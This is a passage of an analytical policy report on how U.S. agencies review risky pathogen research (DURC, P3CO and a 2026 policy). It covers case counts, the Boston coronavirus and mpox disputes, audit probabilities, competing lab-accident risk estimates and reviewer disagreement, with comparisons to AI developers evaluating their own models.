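| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None rejected for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 | Both turned down on scientific merit |
| NIH, projects at outside institutions | Early 2012 | 381 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | Designated DURC |
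| NIH, its own laboratories | Early 2012 | 404 such projects | 0 | None |
| HHS, under P3CO | 2018–2024 | Proposals that NIH referred | 4 | Two funded with changes; enhanced-pathogen work in the other two not funded |

The microbiology journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300 and Nature's publisher about one in 2,600, while NIH flagged one in 38 of its outside projects. The journals screened everything biologists sent them, most of it harmless, whereas NIH counted only projects that already involved a dangerous agent, so its higher rate doesn't mean NIH was stricter.

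The four P3CO projects are even weaker evidence of how well officials found cases than the number suggests. Two had passed peer review in 2013 and lost their funding for the disputed experiments in the 2014 pause, so NIH already knew about them by 2018. The framework's own screening therefore added only two projects, one in 2019 and one in 2024. Between those additions, laboratories all over the world were working on a new coronavirus during the COVID-19 pandemic. House Energy and Commerce Republicans said in an October 2022 letter, which they publicized in *E&C Republicans Question NIH Over Experiment Using More Lethal Monkeypox Virus* (2022), that HHS had implicitly confirmed that its review committee had been inactive since 2019.

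The 2014 pause covered far more projects than P3CO. NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments that fell under the pause, in influenza, SARS and MERS alone. This is partly because the definitions differed: P3CO required a pathogen to be both virulent and transmissible, and the pause didn't. The number of projects in NIH's portfolio that counted as worrying therefore depended heavily on the criteria officials used.

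### Is dangerous research just rare?

The low counts puzzled Rappert because the United States had increased biodefense research funding by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for the sort of work likely to raise concern. Yet commentators kept discussing the same few experiments.

He thinks the habit of judging one experiment at a time is partly responsible. Research builds on earlier work, so a defender of almost any paper can point to a previous study that already hinted at the dangerous result, and no single step looks like the one to stop. The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus followed a long line of funded and published studies. Funders could have asked much earlier whether they wanted that whole line of research, but the review procedures didn't prompt them to.

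Rappert's other explanations concern the reviewers. Many scientists don't recognize a concern, and those who recognize one have no good way to estimate what an unknown person might do with a result at some unknown time. Most reviewers also presume that research is beneficial and expect somebody else to demonstrate the danger. And because funders and journals rarely publish what their reviews found, nobody learns much from the experience of others. This was still a problem in 2026, when GAO reported that HHS tells federal officials how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but doesn't report those numbers more widely.

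A simpler explanation is that reviewers found few cases because there were few to find. The federal biosecurity board expected in 2007 that few projects would count as DURC, and the microbiologists whom Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues brought together agreed that the most worrying work is a tiny fraction of biology. This probably explains most of the journals' low count. A microbiology journal receives many papers on subjects such as gut bacteria and soil, so three worrying manuscripts in 16,000 isn't an absurd number.

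Some researchers may also remove the danger before any reviewer sees it. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research, their collaborators or what they disclosed because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were presumably more likely to respond. Still, the result suggests that scientists see concerns that formal reviews never record, and that reviews might record few concerns because scientists had already dealt with them.

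Rarity explains the NIH figures from 2012 less well. All ten of the projects labeled DURC, out of 785, were outside NIH's own laboratories. If the labels had been assigned at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,500. NIH's own scientists may have been doing safer work, NIH may have counted small projects separately, or reviewers may have been more lenient with their colleagues. We can't tell from the totals which of these explanations is right.

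To find out how many cases officials miss, somebody independent would have to reread a sample of the projects that nobody flagged. Without that check, four referrals could mean that officials found all four existing cases, or four out of forty. Instead, the public has a few cases that came to light by accident.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022 a Boston University team led by Mohsan Saeed posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer-reviewed) about why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused relatively mild disease. The team had made a hybrid of omicron and an older variant. In tests in a high-containment laboratory, the hybrid killed 80 percent of infected mice (Gillum and Vogel, 2022). The university responded that the research had, if anything, made the virus less dangerous. That is a fair description of the hybrid compared with the older variant, but a strange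 one compared with omicron.

Officials at NIH's infectious disease institute hadn't known about the hybrid. Emily Erbelding, who ran the relevant division, said the team's grant application hadn't specified this direction or made clear that the work might enhance the virus. McKnight's Senior Living quoted her as saying that, with proper notice, "we could have put a package forward for review" by HHS. The laboratory's director didn't think he had to give notice, since NIH money hadn't paid for this part of the work. He admitted the guidelines weren't completely clear and called it "a murky world", as Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

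The preprint, however, thanked NIH for five grants. On October 20 Lauer (2022), the NIH official in charge of outside research, asked the university why it did so and what the grants had to do with the experiments. Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, answered five days later that Saeed should not have cited three of them. The first had paid for a laboratory system that his team built for another study and then reused. The second belonged to a Florida institute that had developed a method he borrowed, and the third had supported a set of cells for scientists to share. The remaining two grants had paid for equipment. She described the work as "University-funded" and promised a corrected acknowledgment.

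Both letters are about grant citations. Lauer didn't ask whether the experiment should have gone to the P3CO panel, and Waters didn't address it. But the answer about money largely settled that question, because P3CO applied to proposals for HHS funding. A university could use tools developed with federal money and still keep an experiment outside the review by paying for it with its own funds.

Syra Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity board, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the work "certainly looks like it meets the criteria for P3CO review". Other scientists they interviewed thought the review panel would have approved it, and the virologist Jesse Bloom pointed out that the coronavirus was already widespread and had evolved well beyond the strains in the study. The case is therefore weak evidence that dangerous work was escaping review, but much better evidence that the agency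 responsible for referrals could be unaware of work that a member of the biosecurity board thought it should refer.

### The mpox proposal

The other dispute took place inside NIH. In September 2022, *Science* described plans by Bernard Moss, a poxvirus researcher at the infectious disease institute, to study why one type of mpox virus makes people sicker than another. The experiment might have produced a virus with the severity of one type and the transmissibility of the other. The next month, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked NIH whether anyone had reviewed it under P3CO.

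HHS told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2023 that nobody had formally proposed or planned the experiment. Moss wrote much the same in June, and he and two NIH colleagues repeated it at a meeting in September. But minutes showed that NIH's biosafety committee had approved the project on June 30, 2015, according to a letter excerpted in the House committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024). HHS conceded the approval only after the House committee threatened a subpoena.

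HHS maintained that nobody ever did the riskier experiment. "The committee is looking for an issue where there isn't one," a spokesperson said in The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. The committee's Republican staff replied that HHS had produced no documents showing the experiment was never done, and alleged that NIH withdrew its approval only when the questions started. Both accounts can be true, because scientists often get permission for experiments they never do, and it is hard to produce records of work that didn't happen. The evidence that health officials made misleading statements is much stronger than the evidence of any danger.

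It is also not clear that anyone broke a referral rule, despite the committee's anger. When the biosafety committee met in 2015, P3CO didn't exist, and neither the DURC policy's list nor the funding pause covered mpox. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* reports that the work fell outside the later P3CO definition too, because mpox didn't count as a pathogen with pandemic potential. That reason seems incomplete, because the framework was about the virus that an experiment was expected to produce. The natural viruses may not have met both halves of the definition. The type behind the 2022 outbreak spread widely but rarely killed, and the more lethal one had a fatality rate of around 10 percent, by GAO's figures.

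The House Energy and Commerce Committee noted in a letter to NIH (2023) that the project's public abstract didn't mention the experiment, which was one of many in a large project. Someone reading only the abstract therefore couldn't have raised the question. Nobody outside NIH was in a position to catch it later, because the researcher, the institution and the funding agency were all part of NIH. The committee concluded that the institute could not be trusted to oversee its own research.

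### Written statements and random audits

The 2026 policy addresses some of these failures. The attestation it requires from researchers also applies to scientists in federal laboratories. The institution must have an official certify the application, and must also attest that someone evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's answer is correct. A researcher who failed to raise a concern under the old rules left no record, but must now sign a "no". Three people can also no longer each assume that one of the others has checked.

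A signature doesn't help a researcher who fails to recognize the problem. The annual training that the U.S. government requires institutions to give may help her more. The single federal panel should help with cases like Moss's, because NIH's own committees would no longer have the final review. The Boston experiment is harder to address, because the university would have to identify it and report it in an annual return but would not need the panel's approval first. A privately funded project that needs no federal application also produces no attestation to audit.

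The audit provides a form of second reading, which the older counts lacked. Suppose that four of a year's negative attestations are wrong, and that the panel draws the full 25% at random. Each wrong one has a 75% chance of not being drawn, so the chance that the audit misses all four is 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or 32%. The chance that it draws at least one is 68%.

After drawing a file, auditors still have to recognize the mistake from an application written by someone who thought there was nothing to report. If they recognize half of the wrong attestations they read, each wrong attestation has a 12.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of the four falls to 41%. The audit would then more likely than not find nothing in a year when four risky projects had gone through. If the panel audited 5% of files instead of 25%, the chance of catching at least one would be about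 10%.

The panel may audit at most 25% of negative attestations, but the policy doesn't require it to audit that many, and it also has to review potential DGOF proposals. With 10,000 negative attestations a year, auditing 25% would mean reading 2,500 files, nearly all of them about work as harmless as plant breeding or knee cartilage. The panel could do much better by concentrating on projects that involve harmful microbes. If those made up a fifth of the total and included all four mistakes, the panel could read every one without exceeding the limit. Even if it had only a half chance of recognizing each mistake, it would catch at least one with probability 94%. The policy may not allow this, since it refers to random audits, but the panel could at least sample riskier projects more heavily.

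As of early October 2026, the audit has been set out in writing but has not started. The panel still has to write its procedures, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their committees and certifying officials. The text is also unclear about which files the panel will hold. In one sentence, agencies send the panel the attestations on potential DGOF proposals and certain international projects, but the audit is supposed to cover "all negative attestations".

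### AI developers as their own reviewers

An AI company has more control over what reaches a reviewer than NIH had over Moss's proposal. Its staff choose the tests, run them, decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and advise the executives who want to sell it. The company also has a stronger incentive to find nothing, since crossing a threshold can delay a product it has spent enormous sums on.

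In one respect the companies have been more cautious than the biology rules required. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't established that the model needed them but couldn't rule it out. In February 2026, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. NIH's infectious disease institute had similarly advised its staff to err on the side of inclusion.

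Precaution of this kind is easier when a positive finding doesn't stop the work. Both companies could still release their models, with extra safeguards. A virologist who calls her project potential DGOF research in early October 2026 can't yet get federal money for it, so she has a strong reason to decide that a borderline project doesn't qualify. A developer would have the same incentive at any threshold that meant halting a release, and a record of generous self-reporting at less demanding thresholds is weak evidence of how it would act there.

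In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Later in September both companies joined four others in a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor but has no legal force.

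A leading developer produces few enough major models that evaluators in that position could examine all of them, which biology's reviewers could never do with their cases. No dangerous model would escape merely because it was left out of a sample. The evaluators could still miss things, and they might miss the same thing repeatedly if they used the same tests each time, so the 94% figure from the audit example is too optimistic here. If the company chooses which models and test results they see, they will be in the position of the P3CO panel, which was independent of the researchers but had to wait for NIH to send it cases. To catch what the company's own staff overlook, they would need access to models that the company uses only internally and to those it has already decided are below the threshold.

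## Weighing risks against benefits

Once a project meets the trigger and the funding agency wants to pay for it, the 2026 policy leaves the full assessment of the project's risks and benefits to the virologist and her university's committee. The policy doesn't explain how to write the assessment, and the agencies' guidance isn't due yet. The most detailed official instructions are still in the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), which accompanied the policy that the 2026 one replaced.

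### The questions a committee answers

The committee first considers what someone could do with the results. The virologist intends her list of dangerous changes as warning signs for laboratories that monitor outbreaks, but someone who meant harm could use it as a list of changes to make. The guidance treats results as riskier if people could misuse them directly and soon, without further scientific advances.

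The committee next considers how easily someone could misuse the work, which depends on the skill, money and equipment required. Turning her list into a virus would take a trained person and a good laboratory, which counts in the project's favor. The committee also considers whether the information is new and how widely she will share it. Novelty and wide sharing both raise the risk of misuse, but a list of warning signs is most useful if it is new and every monitoring laboratory has a copy.

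The committee then judges how bad the consequences could be, on a rough scale of minor, moderate or major. It considers how many parts of society would suffer and whether effective vaccines or drugs are widely available.

The guidance has far fewer questions about benefits than about risks. The committee describes how the research could help public health, agriculture or security, what problem it might solve, who would find it useful, how broadly the knowledge would apply, and how soon the benefit might arrive. The committee has to judge whether misuse is feasible, but none of these questions is about how likely the benefit is, so it can list a future vaccine without estimating the chance that anyone will make it.

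To weigh the two sides, the committee considers whether a safer approach could deliver the same benefits, whether the knowledge would help defenders more readily than attackers, and who would gain and who would bear the risk. It then decides whether the benefits are large enough to go ahead. The guidance has no scoring system, and committees may use phrases such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty" instead of numbers. Members are supposed to uncover one another's biases through debate. The U.S. government concedes that risks and benefits are "not always easily quantified in ways that are comparable".

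Rappert pointed out in 2014 that the biosecurity board's 2007 framework and similar schemes set up reviews without specifying how to assess and weigh future benefits and harms. The 2024 guidance gave committees a good set of questions but left this gap, so two committees could give the same answers and still reach different verdicts.

### The eight P3CO criteria

The federal panel that reviewed pandemic pathogen research under the P3CO Framework had a more demanding test. HHS required a project to meet eight criteria:

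1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could address the same question with less risk.
5. The researcher and institution have shown that they can work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
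6. The researchers expect to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows officials to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Only the third criterion directly compares risks and benefits. The others are conditions that a project could fail however valuable it was. The fourth matters most here because it lets reviewers reject a dangerous experiment without estimating its benefits, provided that a safer experiment would yield the same knowledge.

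The fourth criterion is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as "the same question". Supporters of the H5N1 experiments argued that the only definitive way to prove that a particular bird flu virus could evolve to spread between mammals was to make one that did, and on that narrow question they were right. If the question is how to reduce deaths from the next flu pandemic, there are many safer alternatives, including better vaccines and drugs. The researcher who writes the proposal chooses the question, so she can make the criterion easier to meet by choosing a narrow one.

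The panel decided that two of its first three projects had no feasible alternative that was safer and equally effective. HHS published that conclusion without describing the alternatives the panel had considered. In the third case, the panel found part of the work with enhanced pathogens acceptable if the researchers took extra precautions, but NIH's infectious disease institute then moved all the money to approaches that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The institute evidently thought the safer work was worth funding, though that work may not have answered the same question.

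The 2026 policy has no equivalent of the fourth criterion. The new panel has to write its own criteria and could restore it. The panel would do better to make applicants state the practical problem they hope to solve, as well as the scientific question, and to look for other ways to address both.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

The October 2014 funding pause was meant to give the government time to study the risks. That December, the public health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on a virulent flu virus that spreads between people. They multiplied the chance of an accidental pandemic by the number of people it would kill.

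They first needed the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected. American laboratories handling select agents had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then needed the chance that one infection would spread out of control. A simulation had put it at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Using the wider range, the yearly chance of a pandemic is:

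- Low: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%
- High: 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

The number of deaths depends on how many people catch the virus and what share of them die. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. For the share who die, they used 1% for a greatly weakened virus and 60% for one as lethal as H5N1 appeared to be in people:

- Low: 24% × 7 billion × 1% ≈ 17 million deaths
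- High: 38% × 7 billion × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion deaths

*Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrects the original article's estimate of deaths in a pandemic from 2 million–1.4 billion to 20 million–1.6 billion. Multiplying the corrected figures by the chance of a pandemic gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many laboratory-years, nearly all of which would have no deaths.

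They also used the accident record of laboratories inside NIH's infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about 1% per full-time worker each year. By the same method, that rate gives roughly 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They wrote that it could overstate the risk because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets (the usual animal model for human flu) may not spread between people. It could also understate the risk because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels and some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

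### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had led one of the two teams behind the H5N1 papers. In January 2015 he replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that historical averages did not account for the precautions in his laboratory. He started from a lower infection rate and then lowered his risk estimate again for each precaution.

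None of the infections in the American data involved a virus. The records covered 70,000 worker-years, so Fouchier put the rate of viral infection below one in 70,000 per worker-year. The table shows his next steps. Its last column compares his result with Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation for a whole laboratory, using Fouchier's figure of ten people with access to his own laboratory.

| Input | Fouchier's assumption | Reduction in risk |
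|---|---|---|
| Starting infection rate | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 per worker-year, against 0.2% per laboratory-year | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | At least ten times safer | 10 times |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65% of infections | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Prevent 80% of infections | 5 times |
| Treated, vaccinated workers release less virus | One-hundredth as much | 100 times |
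| Quarantine | About one contact instead of 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Half as transmissible | 2 times |

The first four rows bring the laboratory's total chance of an infection below one in a million per year. The last three reduce the chance that an infection spreads from between 5% and 60% to between 0.00025% and 0.003%. Multiplying these probabilities, Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen less than once every 33 billion years. He compared this with the Earth's age of about 5 billion years and described the risk as negligible.

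The reductions in the table multiply to about 40 million, which is the ratio between the two estimates of how often a pandemic might start. The two factors of 100 together contribute a factor of 10,000. Fouchier also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, but that dispute hardly matters if his probability is accepted. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his highest probability would give only about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

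### Which inputs hold up

The starting rate is a weak point in Fouchier's calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that he excluded bacterial infections from the accident count but included bacteria laboratories in the count of laboratory-years. They also objected to treating zero infections as proof of a rate below one in 2,044 laboratory-years. When an event hasn't occurred in a given number of trials, the usual upper limit on its rate is three divided by that number. Three in 2,044 is about 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. The true rate could be much lower, but the records can't show that it is.

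They called Fouchier's tenfold reduction for better containment arbitrary because he had no data for it, although they agreed that the precautions should count for something. In their view, he also counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the workers in the historical records already had them. They thought the evidence supported a five- to eightfold reduction in the amount of virus a treated and vaccinated worker would release, rather than a hundredfold reduction.

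The most serious problem is that several of the precautions can fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. By Fouchier's figures, those two alone make an outbreak 500 times less likely. But if one infection in ten goes unnoticed, they reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. The true share may be higher than one in ten, since Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

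Some accidents bypass the precautions altogether. In the 2014 anthrax and H5N1 incidents, staff sent out samples without knowing how dangerous they were, and the recipients had no reason to use sealed cabinets or take antiviral drugs.

Fouchier was still right that an average over hundreds of laboratories isn't a good estimate for one with sealed cabinets and regular inspections, and the 0.2% rate probably overstates the risk in his. The real figure for a laboratory like his should lie between the two estimates, but they differ by a factor of 40 million, so this narrows it down very little. The dispute is more useful for showing what evidence is missing. Better records of how often exposures go unnoticed would narrow the gap more than further argument about the lethality of H5N1.

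### Counting the benefits

Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. The natural risk exists with or without the research, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the research is worthwhile. It does allow a rough estimate of how much good the research would have to do to be worthwhile.

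A pandemic every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% per year. If laboratory and natural pandemics were equally deadly, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that one laboratory would have to reduce the expected harm from natural pandemics by 0.3% to 3% for each year it operated to break even. Fouchier's figures imply that a reduction of about one part in a billion would be enough. Nobody can measure a benefit of either size, and a supporter and an opponent could both conclude that the same modest contribution to flu surveillance supports their position.

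Accidents are easier to estimate because they have happened before and some have been counted, though the counts are poor. According to the Congressional Research Service, some incidents never become known outside the institution where they occur, and no single database collects the rest. The benefits of an experiment are harder to estimate because they depend on what other scientists do with the result, whether a company turns it into a product, and whether the threatened pandemic occurs. If health officials stockpile a vaccine and no outbreak follows, it is hard to tell whether they prevented one or whether it would never have happened anyway.

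Flu surveillance shows the problem. Experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported sending teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples there had mutations that the ferret experiments had identified. The research was put to use, but Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether it had improved the decisions, because nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than average. They noted that one mutation thought to be dangerous had appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic flu without making the virus more virulent or more transmissible. Scientists had also never identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began.

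They also argued that reviewers usually compare the benefits with the wrong thing. If NIH doesn't fund an experiment, the money goes to other research, so the benefit that counts is what the experiment would add beyond that research. Basic research leads to discoveries nobody expected, as supporters often point out, but this is equally true of the research that would otherwise get the money.

Fouchier's defense also weakens the case for the benefits. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets probably wouldn't spread well in people. If so, its mutations are also a less reliable warning of what might spread in people. He answered that the ferret model is still useful for basic understanding, provided scientists validate the results before applying them to humans. That is reasonable, but basic understanding is a more modest benefit than early warning of a pandemic. Reviewers should make the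 same assumption about human spread when assessing the risks as when assessing the benefits.

### The Gryphon assessment

To try to settle the matter, NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the kinds of research covered by the pause. In its 2016 assessment, Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, only partly quantified the risk of deliberate misuse, and described the benefits in words. Even for accidents, it mainly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than an unaltered one, because there was too little information on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to give a reliable absolute risk.

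A relative estimate can help sort experiments by showing that changing one trait of a virus adds almost nothing to the danger while changing another adds a great deal. But it isn't enough to decide whether an experiment is acceptable. An experiment that makes an accident ten times worse may be acceptable if the original risk was one in a billion but not if it was one in a thousand, so the decision still depends on the absolute risk, which Fouchier and his critics dispute.

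The federal biosecurity board used Gryphon's large quantitative study in its 2016 recommendations. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that some studies shouldn't go ahead because their benefits couldn't justify their risks. Even with that study available, the board recommended using judgment to review each worrying proposal before funding, rather than setting a maximum number of expected deaths. The principles it proposed for these reviews became the basis of the P3CO criteria.

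Some researchers think this was inevitable. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that a risk-benefit assessment can't reliably settle the question because data are missing, the events haven't happened yet, and people tolerate different amounts of risk. Others reply that experts in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. Both are partly right, because an assessment can expose a bad assumption, such as the double-counted vaccines, without being precise enough to decide a close case.

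The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate than the risk of an accident. Lipsitch and Inglesby left it out of their calculation, though they wanted experts to attempt an estimate. They distinguished theft of the virus, by an insider or an outsider, from someone remaking it using the published paper. An accident rate comes from counting accidents among people trying to avoid them. A malicious person chooses the weakest point and may change plans when security improves, so past events are little help in predicting the next one. Published knowledge also stays available indefinitely. A committee may judge correctly that few people could use a result today, but it has no good way to judge how many could in 20 years.

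### The ban and its footnote

The 2026 policy avoids these calculations for one category of research. The U.S. government says there are "clear cases" in which the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research in any circumstances. A ban makes sense if officials are confident in that judgment for the whole category and doubt that reviewers can pick out the exceptions. Lipsitch and Inglesby took a similar view of experiments to make bird flu more transmissible, but they thought other kinds of gain-of-function research might have a better balance of benefits and risks.

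The footnote about weighing the benefits of vaccines and treatments makes the ban less clear-cut. It could mean that a project promising an important vaccine might not count as dangerous gain-of-function research, because its expected benefit offsets the harm. The ban would then itself be a risk-benefit test. Or it could mean only that reviewers should consider such benefits for projects outside the banned category, in which case the ban has no exceptions.

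The text partly supports both readings. The footnote appears twice, each time attached to the consequences in the definition of the banned category, which favors the first reading. But funding for that category is "prohibited", and the policy has no procedure for weighing a benefit against the ban. If the first reading is right, the researcher does the weighing before she applies, when she knows the science best and has most to gain from a favorable answer. The footnote covers only benefits to medical countermeasures. The virologist's list of warning signs would help surveillance, so on a strict reading that benefit wouldn't count.

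Expedited reviews have a similar problem. Agency heads may request one only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, which is much of what the review is supposed to determine. This may be unavoidable in an emergency, but the panel will receive the case from officials who have already reached a conclusion about it. The agencies should specify in their guidance who applies the footnote and at what stage. Otherwise each university will choose its own reading, and the cautious ones will probably treat the ban as absolute.

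### A laboratory trial with AI

Assessments of AI have one advantage over Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation because researchers can measure uplift by experiment. They can give some people an AI system, withhold it from others and compare the results. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of this kind. They recruited 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with ordinary internet resources.

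Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it finished the core series, or four people and five people if the groups were almost equal in size. A separate estimate that pooled the individual tasks suggested that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but its uncertainty interval included the possibility of no effect.

The result is reassuring about those models and those users, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If ten people with AI had completed the series instead of four, their completion rate would have been about twice that of the other group, and the difference could still have been due to chance. The trial is better evidence that AI didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers than that it gave them no help.

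It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who make different mistakes and ask better questions. The models used are now more than a year old. A newer model might not help the novices much more if they failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, but one that is better at diagnosing problems might help a great deal if they failed because they couldn't work out what had gone wrong. By early October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so developers have to judge their newest systems largely from written tests, simulated tasks and expert opinion.

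### Marginal risk and missing benefits

Hong and colleagues measured the difference that AI made, which is the basis of *marginal risk*, AI researchers' term for the risk that a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that repeats a textbook fact adds almost no risk, even if the fact is dangerous. Biology reviewers apply the same idea when they consider whether a result is new or already widely available, and Gryphon applied it when it compared altered viruses with natural ones.

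How much risk an experiment adds depends on what it is compared with. In a reply to a critic, Fouchier (2015) argued that many of the safety objections to gain-of-function research apply equally to work on natural pathogens and so aren't valid reasons to restrict that research alone. This is a fair point about containment in general, but it is less convincing for an experiment that could produce a virus with abilities the natural one lacks, because the altered virus adds a danger of its own.

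An AI developer can compare its model with an internet search, a human expert or the AI models already on the market. The last comparison usually makes a new model look safest. If each release is only slightly more helpful than its predecessor, each adds little risk, but the total after ten releases may be large. Rappert found the same weakness in reviews of single experiments, where there was always an earlier paper that had gone almost as far. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include not meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Developers could guard against a gradual build-up of risk by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before any of these systems existed.

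Reviews should assess marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, as Lipsitch and Inglesby argued for research funding, but AI developers seldom measure protective benefits as carefully as harm. Their capability thresholds define dangerous abilities, so they test for those. A company also doesn't have to prove to a funder that its product is useful, because sales are enough evidence for its purposes. But sales are weak evidence that a model helps anyone stop an epidemic or secure a hospital's computers.

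Protective benefits are also harder to test than risks. An evaluator can find out within weeks whether a model helps a novice complete a laboratory task. To test whether it helps health officials detect an outbreak sooner, the evaluator must work with those officials and wait for an outbreak, or at least simulate one realistically. In cybersecurity, a test can show that a model finds flaws in software, but the benefit depends on whether the software's owners repair them before an attacker exploits them.

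Existing methods could measure some of this. Researchers could give an AI system to half of a group of public health laboratories, present all of them with the same simulated outbreak, and record how quickly each identified the cause. This would be a protective counterpart to the trial by Hong and colleagues, with the same limitation of testing particular people with particular models. It would still give reviewers a measured benefit to compare with the measured uplift, which the biology committees have rarely had.

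## Whether different reviewers reach the same verdict

The virologist's university committee has to weigh her project's risks against its benefits without a scoring system, and so does the committee at every other university. If two committees would judge the same project differently, the outcome depends partly on where the researcher works, and some universities protect the public more than others. There is very little research on how often this happens. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) compared 67 people's judgments of the same four projects.

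### Eighteen experts and four student projects

The projects came from iGEM, an international competition in which teams of students, mostly undergraduates, spend a summer engineering organisms. Eighteen of the reviewers had experience assessing DURC. The other 49 were recent competitors who knew much less about it. Reviewers could assess as many of the four projects as they liked, and each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers and 27 to 30 student reviewers.

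| Project | Intended benefit | Possible misuse or harm | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects that carry a protective virus to crops | Prevent bacterial disease in plants | Someone might spread a harmful virus the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Proteins with building blocks not found in nature | A wider range of protein designs | New toxins, or designs that are harder to detect | None |
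| A fungus that kills cockroaches more effectively | Better pest control | The approach might strengthen other pathogens | None |
| Bacteria that make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug | Cheaper research on mental health treatments | Theft, crime and accidental exposure | 1 of 8 |

Each reviewer read a four- to eight-page summary and answered questions adapted from the federal government's 2014 guide for universities, much of which reappeared in the 2024 guidance. They then rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 to 5 and chose among eight safeguards, which ranged from extra training to stopping the project.

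For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the scale's five points, with one experienced reviewer putting the risk at or near the bottom and another at or near the top. The average ratings for three of the four projects were statistically indistinguishable. The experts considered the cockroach fungus the least risky, and none of them would have stopped it. Yet iGEM's organizers regard that project as a near miss and adopted new rules on gain-of-function work afterward. The student team hadn't addressed misuse at all, which may have worried the organizers more than the fungus did.

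Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of the safeguards for a project, which is hardly better than chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.4 of the eight safeguards, or about 30%. Two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time, mostly on safeguards that neither chose. Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, which few experts wanted to do, and 53% on the six milder safeguards.

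Greene and colleagues found no evidence that the experts' ratings varied less than the students', though they had expected this because experts might share a body of knowledge. On average, the experts rated the risks lower, at 2.3 against the students' 2.9. The experts were also much further apart on the more general question of what share of current synthetic biology research could be DURC. Both groups had the official definition to refer to and gave nearly the same average, a little under half, but the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

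Reviewers' risk ratings had no significant correlation with how excited they were about a project, how well they knew the topic or how large they thought the benefits would be. The data therefore don't support the idea that reviewers disagree because those who like a project play down its dangers.

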